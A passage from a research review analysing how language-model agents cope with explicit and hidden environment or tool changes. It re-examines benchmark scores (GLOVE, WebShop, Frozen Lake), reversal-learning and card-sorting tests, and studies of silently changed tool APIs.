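| Frozen Lake, moved holes | 0 → 5 → 0 | 85 → 0 → 0 | 80 → 0 → 45 | 85 → 0 → 0 | 80 → 15 → 0 |
| Mountain Car | 85 → 75 → 55 | 100 → 100 → 90 | 95 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 → 100 | 100 → 95 → 70 |
| WebShop, "warm color" | 82.5 → 87.5 | 100 → 75 | 100 → 81.2 | 98.8 → 75 | 98.8 → 75 |
| Frozen Lake, two goals | 0 → 0 | 47.5 → 50 | 62.5 → 57.5 | 67.5 → 50 | 62.5 → 50 |

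After the visible changes, GPT-4o with plain retrieval fell from 85% to 0% in the shop and on the lake, and stayed near 100% with the weaker engine. After the hidden changes, its score dropped from 100 to 75 in the shop and rose from 47.5 to 50 on the lake. Most of the contrast between the two kinds of change comes from how the benchmark awards points and what each agent had learned before the change.

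The benchmark's most consistent result is the drop in success in the shop. Plain retrieval, Voyager and Generative Agents were each tested with seven models, for a total of 21 agents. These agents succeeded in 65% to 100% of rounds before the correct button changed, and all 21 scored 0% after each of the two changes. MemoryBank scored 20% to 35% after the first change and 15% to 30% after the second.

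The paper's overview table does not show this collapse. Its entry for GPT-4o in the shop is "5 → 5", and the caption describes each cell as the change caused by a drift. But GPT-4o's four memory agents averaged about 84% in the source environment, 5% after the first drift and 5% after the second. The explicit columns therefore appear to compare the two drifts with each other and leave out the source environment, whereas the hidden columns compare results before and after a drift.

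How bad the zeros are depends on whether the agent's memory kept updating after the change, which is unclear. Yin and Du call plain retrieval "static memory" in places, but they also write that memory updates during a run. If the memory was frozen, the model read the same old examples in every round, and twenty failures are little more than one failure repeated. If it kept growing, the agent went on clicking the old button even as it stored records of its failures. Old successes could still have kept it from retrieving those records, because it fetches only a few matching records and by then might have held seventeen old successes for that page.

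### Showing the agent a whole shopping trip

Plain retrieval shows the model isolated steps. Yin and Du tested whether showing the model the whole route from search to purchase would help it interpret its situation and rely less on a single remembered click. In the shop with the advertisement page, they gave the agent one complete, successful shopping trip from the source environment at every decision.

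The success rate before the change rose from 85% to 95%. After each change it was 0%, the same as with plain retrieval. The comparison rows match GPT-4o's scores exactly, so these results probably also come from GPT-4o, in a single run of twenty rounds.

The test makes it unlikely that retrieval failed because its examples were too short. It doesn't show that more context is useless after a change, because the added context was also recorded before the change. A complete trip that ends with a click on the old button still shows the agent the wrong action. A trip recorded after the change, or a mix of old successes and new failures, would have tested whether the model can weigh conflicting evidence.

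### How much of the damage came from memory

An agent's performance may fall after a change because the agent is following stale records or because the changed environment is harder. Agents without memory help to separate these causes, since they have no stale records to follow.

In the shop, the seven agents without memory averaged 28% before the change, 16% after the first change and 3% after the second. The first change therefore made the page somewhat harder for an agent that had never seen it, and the second made it nearly impossible. After the first change, the 21 agents at 0% scored an average of 16 points below the agents without memory. After the second, stale memory could lower scores very little, because they were already near zero without it. But these agents missed the chance to learn the new button, and MemoryBank's 24% average shows that an agent could learn it at least some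 of the time.

On the lake, Qwen2.5-7B without memory crossed the original map in every round and never crossed either changed map. Its scores were the same with plain retrieval, so stale memory isn't needed to explain this model's drop in scores. The changed maps were passable, as the same agent showed by crossing them in at least 75% of rounds once it had the repair module. But the benchmark doesn't include an agent that starts with an empty memory on the changed map and builds it up there, so it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from false records and how much from having to learn a harder map.

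The effect of a change also varied between agents. On the first changed map, 11 of the 28 memory agents still succeeded in at least 70% of rounds, including all four with Llama-3.3-70B and all four with Qwen3-30B. On the second, 24 of the 28 scored zero. Yin and Du suggest that the first change was mild enough for high-capacity models to handle without help. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored 0% on the first changed map with plain retrieval, which doesn't fit that explanation.

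A more likely reason is that the moved holes blocked some routes but not others. Llama-3.3-70B with plain retrieval succeeded in 85% of rounds both before and after the first change, as it would if its usual route had stayed clear. In that case, the records it relied on would still have been true, and it would have had hardly any drift to adapt to. The agents' routes would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

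In Mountain Car, few agents could show an effect, because DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B never reached the hilltop, before or after the change, with or without memory, while Grok-3 and Qwen3-30B reached it every time with memory. Memory mostly kept helping the other two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. After the second change, GPT-4o succeeded in 55% of rounds without memory and in 70% to 100% with it. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 30% without memory and in 70% to 95% with three of the memory designs. With MemoryBank, its success rate dropped from 90% to 0%, which Yin and Du don't explain. An explicit change did little harm here, presumably because the remembered actions still worked.

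### Putting the shop's two scores on one scale

The difference between counting successes and counting points goes back to the original shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, defined the reward for a purchase as

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + price met) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

Here r_type is a factor that lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong type of product, and "price met" is 1 if the item is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. A request for two attributes, one colour and a maximum price has four scored parts, so an agent that gets everything right except the colour earns 3/4. This probably explains why a wrong colour seems to earn 0.75 points in the "warm color" task, although Yin and Du don't describe how that task is scored.

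Yao and colleagues report two measures for the same purchases. The task score is 100 times the average reward, and the success rate is the share of purchases with a reward of 1. Their best model had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%, while human experts had a task score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%. The two measures thus normally differ by twenty or thirty points even when nothing in the shop has changed.

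If a wrong colour earns 0.75 and the agent gets everything else right, the share of purchases in the right colour is (score − 75) / 25. GPT-4o's fall from 100 to 75 with plain retrieval would then mean that this share fell from 100% to 0%. The conversion is an inference, and it works only for models that rarely make other mistakes. GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B fit reasonably well, since their memory agents scored between 86 and 100 before the change.

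After conversion, the apparent 75-point gap between visible and hidden changes in the shop almost disappears for these four models. Plain retrieval and Voyager have a success rate of 0% after both changes. MemoryBank's success rate is 25% to 30% after the colour changes and 20% to 35% after the button first changes. Generative Agents scores 0% after both with three of the models, and with Grok-3 it gets the colour right in 30% of rounds and the button in none.

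The common scale removes a reason to think that hidden drift did less damage, but it doesn't mean the two kinds of change are equally hard to handle. Choosing among buttons and choosing a colour differ in the number of options and the odds of a lucky guess.

### When a reward reversal raises the score

In the two-goal lake, the average score of the four memory agents rose for five of the seven models when the rewards were swapped, even though the swap should hurt an agent that had learned the better goal.

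| Model | Average before the swap | Average after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 88.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.9 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 52.5 |

Many of these agents may already have settled on the half-point goal, as suggested earlier for Qwen2.5-7B. Yin and Du don't propose this explanation, but their scores can be used to test it.

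Suppose an agent reaches the full-point goal in f of its twenty rounds and the half-point goal in h of them. Its score out of 100 is

5f + 2.5h

If the agent makes the same journeys after the swap, its score becomes 2.5f + 5h, a change of 2.5(h − f). Its score rises if it had mostly gone to the lesser goal and falls if it had mostly gone to the better one. An agent that only reaches the lesser goal can't score more than 50, so any score above 50 before the swap proves that the agent had reached the better goal at least once.

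Nine of the 28 memory agents scored above 50 before the swap, and all nine scored lower after it, falling from an average of 74 to 49. The other 19 all improved, from an average of 29 to 79. The explanation predicts this split, though agents with low scores before the swap also had more room to improve.

The strongest evidence comes from four agents that scored 100 after the swap, two with Llama-3.3-70B and two with Qwen2.5-7B. A score of 100 requires a full point in every round, including the first. The agents could not have known about the swap before that first reward, so they must already have been heading for the goal that had been worth less. Their earlier scores of 40 or 42.5 fit this pattern, and they had no need to adapt.

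The effects of stale memory should appear in the nine agents that had found the better goal before the swap. None scored above 57.5 afterward, and seven scored exactly 50, the score an agent would get by going to the formerly better goal in every round. Psychologists use the term perseveration for continuing with the formerly best choice after the rule has changed. Three of Qwen3-30B's four agents followed this pattern, scoring 85 or 90 before the swap and 50 after it.

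Its fourth agent, with MemoryBank, fell from 90 to 37.5. With a score that low, it must have ended at least five rounds without reaching any goal. As its old records faded, it may have forgotten the safe path as well as the outdated rewards.

The explanation doesn't fit every agent. GPT-4o with plain retrieval scored 47.5 before the swap and only 50 after it. The first score could come from nineteen visits to the lesser goal, but if the agent had settled there, its score should have nearly doubled after the swap. It may have failed in about half of the first twenty rounds, found the better goal late, and kept going there after the swap. A total over twenty rounds combines early mistakes with the agent's final choice, so a low score doesn't show which goal the agent preferred by the end.

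DeepSeek-V3.2 with MemoryBank went from 10 to 82.5, but it may have improved simply because it had twenty more rounds to practise. A score of 10 means that it reached a goal in at most four of its first twenty rounds, so it had hardly settled on any approach. A no-shift control, a matched run in which nothing changes, would show how much these agents improve with practice alone. Yin and Du don't report one for this setting.

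The paper concludes from GPT-4o's hidden-drift scores that agents with memory lose more than agents without it. But in the frozen-lake task, agents without memory scored zero throughout, so their scores could not fall. Even the agents with memory that kept walking to the wrong goal scored about 50 points higher, because they still knew a way across the ice, although the rewards they remembered were out of date.

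### Which colour the models already thought was warm

In the hidden WebShop setting, agents without memory scored higher with six of the seven models after the rewarded colour changed from yellow to red. These agents carry nothing over between rounds, so they can't have learned from practice. The higher scores must come either from chance or, as suggested earlier for Qwen3-30B, from the new rule matching what the models already assumed.

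The second explanation can be checked with the same conversion as above, again assuming that the agents got everything but the colour right. Each score then implies how many of the twenty purchases were yellow before the change, or red after it. The two smallest models are excluded because they made too many other errors.

| Model, without memory | Score with yellow rewarded | Implied yellow purchases | Score with red rewarded | Implied red purchases |
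|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 6 | 87.5 | 10 |
| Grok-3 | 76.2 | 1 | 96.2 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 4 | 95 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.2 | 13 | 80 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If a model's preference stays the same, its yellow purchases in one phase and its red purchases in the other should add up to about 20, or fewer if it sometimes buys another colour. The sums range from 16 to 20. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model that seems to have preferred yellow, is also the only one that did worse after the change. This supports the idea that most of the models took "warm" to mean red from the start. It is still an inference, because Yin and Du don't list the purchases and GPT-4o's small improvement could easily be chance.

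The models' assumptions also affect the comparison between stale memory and no memory. With GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all four memory designs beat the agent without memory before the change and lost to it afterwards. For Grok-3 with plain retrieval, the memory agent fell from 96.2 to 75, while the agent without memory rose from 76.2 to 96.2. The 21-point gap after the change may therefore not be due to stale memory alone.

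If the change had gone from red to yellow, Grok-3 without memory would probably have ended near 76, about level with a memory agent that kept buying red. Memory would then have seemed to do no harm, even though the memory agent would have been making the same kind of mistake. An agent without experience does well whenever the tool happens to match its default, so Xu and colleagues run each change in both directions in their tool tests.

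An agent's score can rise even when it fails to adapt. With Qwen2.5-7B, three of the memory agents rose from between 30 and 50 to exactly 75, the score for buying the wrong colour, yellow, every time. They probably got better at completing purchases but kept buying yellow.

### What the repeated runs add

Only one setting, the explicit lake with Qwen3-30B, has repeated runs. Yin and Du ran plain retrieval and MemoryBank ten times each, with twenty rounds in each phase. They also ran each with the repair module, starting from an identical copy of its source memory. Every agent crossed the original map in all 200 rounds.

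In every run, plain retrieval succeeded in exactly 16 of 20 rounds on the first changed map, but it failed all 200 rounds on the second. The agent would get 16 successes each time if it fell into a hole four times, then found a way round it and kept to that route, but the paper doesn't give the order of successes and failures. With the same model and memory design, an agent can therefore cope with one visible change and fail completely at the next.

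MemoryBank averaged 65.5% on the first changed map, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points. Eight of its ten runs tied with the repaired version at 80%, and the average and standard deviation imply that the other two scored 0% and 15%. MemoryBank either did as well as the others or failed almost completely, and a single run would have shown only one of these outcomes.

On the second map it averaged 18.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The single run in the main results scored 55%, almost five standard deviations above that average. Either that run was very unusual or the procedure was different. In both cases, small differences between memory designs in the single-run tables are not very reliable.

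The repaired agents did better on the second map in all ten pairs of runs. They scored 75 points higher than plain retrieval and 56.5 points higher than MemoryBank (95% confidence interval 51.2 to 61.8). If improvement and decline were equally likely, all ten results would go in the same direction in about 1 of 512 experiments. Correcting for four planned comparisons gives the reported p-value of 0.0078. On the first map, the difference for MemoryBank was inconclusive.

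The ten runs used the same maps and model, so they show how much results vary between repetitions but do not show what would happen on another map. None of the hidden settings has repeated runs. GPT-4o's rise from 47.5 to 50 after the reward reversal is no larger than what one extra visit to the half-point goal would add.

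## Laboratory tests of silent rule reversals

The GLOVE benchmark reports only totals over twenty rounds. Psychologists studying how people cope with changed rules have long used tests that record every choice, and researchers now give these tests to language models. Some of these experiments also include human players for comparison, or a control condition in which the rules stay the same.

### Reversal learning and card sorting

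In a reversal-learning task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options and learns after each choice whether it won. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a version in which one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the better option stops being better after 50 trials. Only the wins and losses reveal the change, so this is a very simple form of hidden drift. The paper tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a reversal task. On average, Centaur moved away from the old option only weakly, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

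The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from the 1940s. The player sees four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and matches a new card to one of them. The correct match depends on one attribute, which the player has to work out from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct answers, the rule switches to another attribute without notice. Psychologists count perseverative errors, in which the player still follows an old rule, separately from other errors.

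Feedback in card sorting is not random, so one error after a run of correct answers shows that the rule has changed. In reversal learning, chance affects the feedback, so a single loss can occur even when the rule hasn't changed.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people 64 rounds each of a card-sorting task, with a new rule after every eight consecutive correct answers. Four models made significantly more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well. But those four models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern.

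Even a perfect player would show this pattern, which looks like rigidity. After each rule change, the player makes one unavoidable error by following the old rule, then guesses between the two remaining attributes and is wrong half the time. If every card clearly separates the three attributes, this results in about six perseverative errors and four others over 64 rounds. The share of perseverative errors is therefore a poor measure of rigidity unless the number of errors is also known.

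Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They scored each completed rule by dividing the five consecutive correct answers it required by the number of guesses the player used. One unavoidable error lowers this score to 5/6, or 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78, and 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves. The best models matched or exceeded the human range when the cards were described in text, but models generally did worse with images. With images, weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or returned to a rule that the feedback had ruled out.

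The models in this test could see all their earlier moves. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that this doesn't reveal the answer, because the history contains only choices and feedback, and the model still has to infer the rule. The results show that strong models can abandon an outdated rule when a single error disproves it and there are only three or four possible rules.

### Two planets and three hidden states

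Wang, Ward and Zhang tested models with noisy feedback. The model plays a space explorer who chooses between planets E and V, and each choice wins or loses 100 coins. The game has three hidden states: E wins 80% of the time and V 20%, the reverse, or both win 50% of the time. On the fixed schedule, the states change in a set order. On the random schedule, each change is equally likely to lead to either of the other two states.

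DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 completed 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule. Every prompt contained the full history of choices and outcomes and a warning that the better planet might change several times. The model had to answer with a single letter.

The number of wrong choices in the table is the paper's measure of lost reward divided by the reward lost with one wrong choice. This number covers the first 20 trials after a change, or fewer if the state changes again sooner.

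| Player | Schedule | Switches after a loss | Perseveration, in trials | Wrong choices after a change | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 13.5 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 7.7 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 6.7 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 5.3 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 7.7 | 120 |
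| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 6.2 | 131 |
| People | Separate task | 49.5% | 2.9 | 5.9 | 137 |

All three models stayed with an option after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after a loss much less often than people did. A low switching rate can be reasonable, because even the better planet loses a fifth of the time, and the ideal observer described earlier switches only after two more losses than wins. Perseveration is a more informative measure. People stayed with the formerly better planet for 2.9 trials on average, close to the 3.3 that the ideal observer needs in the simpler case, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 stayed for about 7 trials on the fixed schedule.

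The longer perseveration on the random schedule is harder to interpret because the measure can include correct choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent, although the models also lost less reward. They measure perseveration by how long a player keeps choosing the planet that was better in the last state without a tie. On the random schedule, a state in which planet E is better can lead to a tie and then back to the same state. By the paper's definitions, this happens in a quarter of cases, and staying with E is then correct. Such cases raise the perseveration figure and lower the number of wrong choices, which is the pattern in the table. The paper doesn't mention excluding them.

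DeepSeek-V3.2's averages of 19.6 and 27.4 exceed the maximum length of a state, which is 16 trials. The count must therefore continue into later states, where the old choice may be right again. The model was clearly slow to adapt, but it didn't make 27 wrong choices in a row.

### Why total wins can mislead

Wang, Ward and Zhang argue that a high win total can hide rigid behaviour, because all three models won more often on the random schedule than on the fixed one even though they perseverated longer. Similarly, Gemini-3-Flash won 136 times on the random schedule and people won 137, although the model stayed with the old planet more than three times as long.

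The total number of wins is also a weak measure because choosing by coin toss on every trial wins 125 times on average, whatever state the game is in, which is only 12 wins from the human average. On the fixed schedule, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 won fewer than that, with 120 and 84 wins.

They could do worse than chance because the state changes soon after the player finds the better planet but otherwise lasts the full 16 trials. A slow player therefore spends most of the game on the wrong planet. Even so, always choosing the same planet would win about 100 to 115 times on the fixed schedule. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 84 times, which suggests that its few switches were also badly timed.

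The human figures are only a rough reference. The results list them under "Task 2" rather than under either of the models' schedules, and the paper doesn't describe how that task differed.

### Learning too little from losses

To find out why the models were slow to switch, Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a simple learning model to each player's choices. It gives each planet a value Q. After an outcome r, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the chosen planet moves part of the way towards that outcome:

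Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

The learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. Suppose the better planet has a value of 0.6, its average outcome when it wins 80% of the time. With the human learning rate for losses, 0.755, a single loss lowers this value to −0.61. With DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on the fixed schedule, 0.026, the value falls only to 0.56. The loss appears in the prompt but has almost no effect on the model's next choice.

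Gemini-3-Flash's rate of 0.26 is ten times higher, so weak learning from losses doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Its choices also follow small differences in value very consistently. If one planet's value is 0.3 higher, the fitted model predicts that Gemini-3-Flash will choose it about 90% of the time and people about 60%. Gemini-3-Flash may therefore stay with a planet that has lost much of its lead.

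These numbers depend on the learning model. When the researchers let the value of the unchosen planet change too, Gemini-3-Flash's learning rate for losses fell to 0.14. They caution against reading such estimates as direct measurements of how a player thinks. Still, the comparison suggests that similar delays can have different causes.

### When a group of tools stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to agents that use tools. The agent schedules meetings and has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. All fifteen tools accept the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions, but only one group works at a time.

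Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B. After turn 40, the run splits into three copies. B keeps working in the first copy, the no-shift control. A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. The two copies with a change split again after turn 65, and the runs end after 90 turns. Ye repeated this 16 times for each of four models. Because the copies have the same history before they split, comparing them separates the effect of the change from the effect of the agent's earlier actions.

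The changes are silent in that the agent gets no notice of them, but calling a group that doesn't work returns a failure message. The message doesn't identify which group works now. By the definitions used here, the changes are explicit drift that shows in the next state.

Ye measures how consistently an agent uses the working group. The share s is the fraction of its calls for finding a free time that go to this group after a change. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the shares for all the changes so far:

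Φ = s₁ × s₂ × …

Each turn also has a route class, based on whether the agent called only the working group, the working group and one or both of the others, or only groups that didn't work. Task completion is a more lenient measure, which counts a turn as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action.

An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool every turn completes every task, but it has a share of 0.5, and its set-shifting accuracy is 0.25 after two changes and 0.125 after three. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. In the control, where nothing changed after turn 40, it completed 98% of turns, but its set-shifting accuracy was 0.28.

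The table compares the three copies from turn 41 to turn 65.

| Model | Completion, B keeps working | Completion, A works again | Completion, C works for the first time | Set-shifting accuracy, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.15 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.06 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest set-shifting accuracy with group C, but GPT-5.5 completes more tasks. In the control, changing to a new group also did more harm than returning to an old one. For MiMo-V2.5, completion fell by 40 percentage points when C became the working group and by only 1 when A returned. This agent was probably still calling A alongside B, so it didn't need to detect the return.

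GPT-5.5 had more trouble when the switch to group C came later. When group A returned at turn 41 and C took over at turn 66, the model completed 69% of turns, compared with 100% when A kept working.

Tool descriptions also affected how many groups of tools an agent called. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one per turn when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. Low set-shifting accuracy can therefore reflect how an agent understands its tools as well as how it responds to a change.

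### Seeing a failure without acting on it

In one of Ye's runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started with group A and never tried another group, even after B and then C became the working group. On turn 41 it called two tools from group A and wrote "All failed" in its reasoning. It then took a meeting time from a tool for comparing time zones, drafted the email and finished. It did much the same on the next nine turns.

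MiMo-V2.5 responded differently in another run. When C became the working group, the model increased its calls to A and B from three to eight in one turn but didn't call C. Its reasoning listed the individual tools that had failed but didn't mention the possibility that a whole group had stopped working.

Only some of these failures count as perseveration, which requires an established habit. Ye therefore checked whether each agent had settled on B just before C took over, meaning that it sent at least 80% of its calls to B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had done so in 12 of 16 runs, and in those runs, whenever it failed to use C, it went back to B. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs, so most of its failures were not perseveration.

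A clearer error message didn't help much. Ye replaced the bare failure message with one saying the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stayed at about 0.35, though these comparisons rest on only four or five runs with the new message. Telling both models to switch groups after a failure had a much larger effect.

Six runs with Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that GPT-5.5 is not the only model that calls several groups. After the change to C, Claude completed 99% of turns while also calling other groups. When A later returned, 97% of Claude's calls went to A.

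### Revising several records after one error

A change often makes more than one of an agent's stored records false. The agent can correct these records one at a time, or infer from one error that a different set of rules now applies. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents a task that distinguishes these two strategies.

The player sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reverse without notice. A player who gets "baf" wrong after a reversal can infer that all the rules have reversed, and so answer "zir" correctly the first time it appears after the change. A player who corrects only the answer for "baf" will get "zir" wrong too.

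Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the player answered these trials correctly significantly more often than chance. In a session with twelve reversals, this requires at least ten correct answers. The 11 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, met this standard in 16.2% of sessions, and the larger ones met it more often. Four proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, met it more often than the open-weight models did, and people met it more often still.

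The comparison with people is uneven because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 human sessions in which players scored below 80% overall. This cut-off probably raised the share of human sessions that showed inference. A player who remembered the answers perfectly but relearned each word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials, or about 83% accuracy. A few more mistakes would exclude that player, whereas a player who inferred the reversal could make many more before being excluded.

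The open-weight models were also given a different history. After each trial, the researchers added the correct answer and its reward to the prompt, whatever the model had predicted, so the prompt contained a record of correct play and never showed the results of the model's own mistakes. The test therefore measures whether the models could recognise a reversal in that record, but not whether they would have collected the evidence themselves.

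Training the open-weight models on other sessions of the same task, with different words and trial orders, greatly raised the share of sessions that showed inference, to 76.1%. The models could apparently learn to treat one contradiction as evidence about all four words. However, the two sets of rules were exact opposites, so every change reversed all the answers. An agent that applied the same inference after a single web page changed would discard many records that were still true.

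### From short games to long-running agents

Two-option tasks let experimenters measure an agent's response to a change trial by trial, because they always know the right choice. These tasks also rule out some explanations for a failure. The models in the planet game could see their full history, knew both options and received feedback after every choice, so their delays can't have come from a failed search of memory or from not knowing what else to try.

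An agent with an experience bank may face both of those problems. It sees only the records it retrieves, so its prompt may omit recent failures. It may also have to find an option it has never used, as when group C became the working group. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a task that makes this search harder. An agent first learns that two objects together activate a device. The rule then silently changes so that a different object alone is enough, and the agent must work out both the new object and the new kind of rule.

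Changes are also much more frequent in the planet game than in most real services. Each state lasts at most 16 trials, so a run of 250 trials contains at least 15 changes, and the prompt warns that changes will come. An agent that has used the same tool successfully for months has less reason to expect a change, so it needs more evidence before it switches, as in the earlier calculation. A test with rapid reversals can't measure that longer delay.

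AdaExploreBench, the benchmark with four actions and a hidden scoring rule, comes closer to a long-running task and includes newer models. Wang, Lai and colleagues compared runs with and without a rule change, using a scale on which random choices average 0 and perfect choices score 100. Removing the change raised the average score of eight models by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol, which scored 61.9 with the change, gained almost nothing. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had hardly learned the original rule.

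The agents could also choose their own cases to test before and after the change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated an average of 16 earlier tests after the rule changed, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Sol, but it was slightly less accurate at identifying what had changed (44.5% compared with 47.6%). Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about 10 and scored 63.7%, the highest of the eight models.

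## Tools and software that change with and without an error

Agents that book meetings or edit files do so by calling tools, which are functions with names and named inputs called parameters. The company behind a tool can change it at any time. If an agent then repeats an old call, it may get an error, or the call may run without an error but do something different from before.

### One meeting, two changes

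Suppose an agent has learned to book an hour-long meeting by sending a calendar service a title, a start time and a "duration" of 60. The service then changes in one of two ways.

In one case, the service renames "duration" to "length" and rejects parameters it doesn't recognise:

1. The agent sends a duration of 60.
2. The service returns an error that names the unknown parameter, and it stores nothing.
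3. The agent reads the current tool definition and sends a length of 60. The calendar now shows an hour-long meeting.

In the other case, the name stays the same, but the service starts counting in seconds instead of minutes:

1. The agent sends a duration of 60.
2. The service returns its usual "accepted" message and stores a one-minute meeting.
3. The agent tells the user that the meeting is booked.

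The right value would have been 3,600. The rename is explicit drift because an error in the next state reveals it. The new unit is hidden drift because the response is the same as before. The agent learns of the problem only if it reads the meeting back or the user complains.

A rename doesn't always cause an error. In one change that Xu and colleagues tested, a calendar's "attendees" field became "guests", and the service ignored fields it didn't recognise. An agent that used the old name got the usual acknowledgement but created a meeting without participants. Whether the agent sees an error depends on both what changed and how the service handles outdated calls.

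Some commercial services accept malformed calls without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Xu et al., 2026) deliberately sent such calls to production services, and four of the five endpoints tested with an undeclared parameter ignored it without an error. Of 61 rules that the services stated only in prose, 44 could be broken without causing an error, compared with none of the 111 rules that a machine could check. *SilentProbe* also describes a "silent drop", in which the service discards a search filter and returns a plausible list with too many items.

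### Noticing an error and noticing a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how often agents notice errors and wrong values. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most trials one tool call had one of four faults. Three of the faults returned an error: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that seemed to have a new name. With the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

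Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be chance. The rate for the renamed parameter was 91.2%, almost the same as for the other errors.

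These rates cover only what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. Each fault lasted for only one call. The old name of a renamed parameter worked again after the error, so the trials didn't test whether agents could adapt to a permanent rename.

Some of the wrong values, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, also contradicted other information. The agent gets no such clue about the one-minute meeting, because it receives only an acknowledgement.

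Noticing a fault didn't clearly help agents recover from it. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it did recover more often, but part of this gap came from differences between the models.

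With wrong values, the recovery rate was 60.4%, barely below the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. But recovery is judged only by the final state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the environment doesn't change, so the trial can still count as recovered.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out another problem with such tests. After a fault, later calls may show the true state to one agent but not to another, so both can fail in the same way even though only one had the evidence to correct its mistake.

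### Agents with experience of an older version

Kraishan's agents had no earlier experience with their tools. In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues gave agents such experience and then changed the tool. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail.

Two groups of agents first completed a task, such as scheduling an event, on one version. The attempt counted only if the service had stored the right result. The agents then received a similar task in the same conversation. This final task ran on the same version for one group, whose experience was still valid, and on the other version for the second group, whose experience was out of date. A third group did only the final task.

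Three of the changes affected names or values that a tool definition can list: "attendees" became "guests", an end time became a duration, and the priorities "urgent" through "low" became "p0" through "p3". Four others changed what a number meant: whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest, whether day 0 is Monday or Sunday, whether January is month 1 or 0, and whether a duration is in minutes or seconds.

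The services never returned an error for an outdated call, but the agent could always search the current documentation and use other tools to see what the service had stored. Complete documentation explained what each value meant, while incomplete documentation gave only the type or range, such as an integer from 1 to 4 for priority. When the documentation was incomplete, the first request explained what the numbers meant in its version, but the final request did not.

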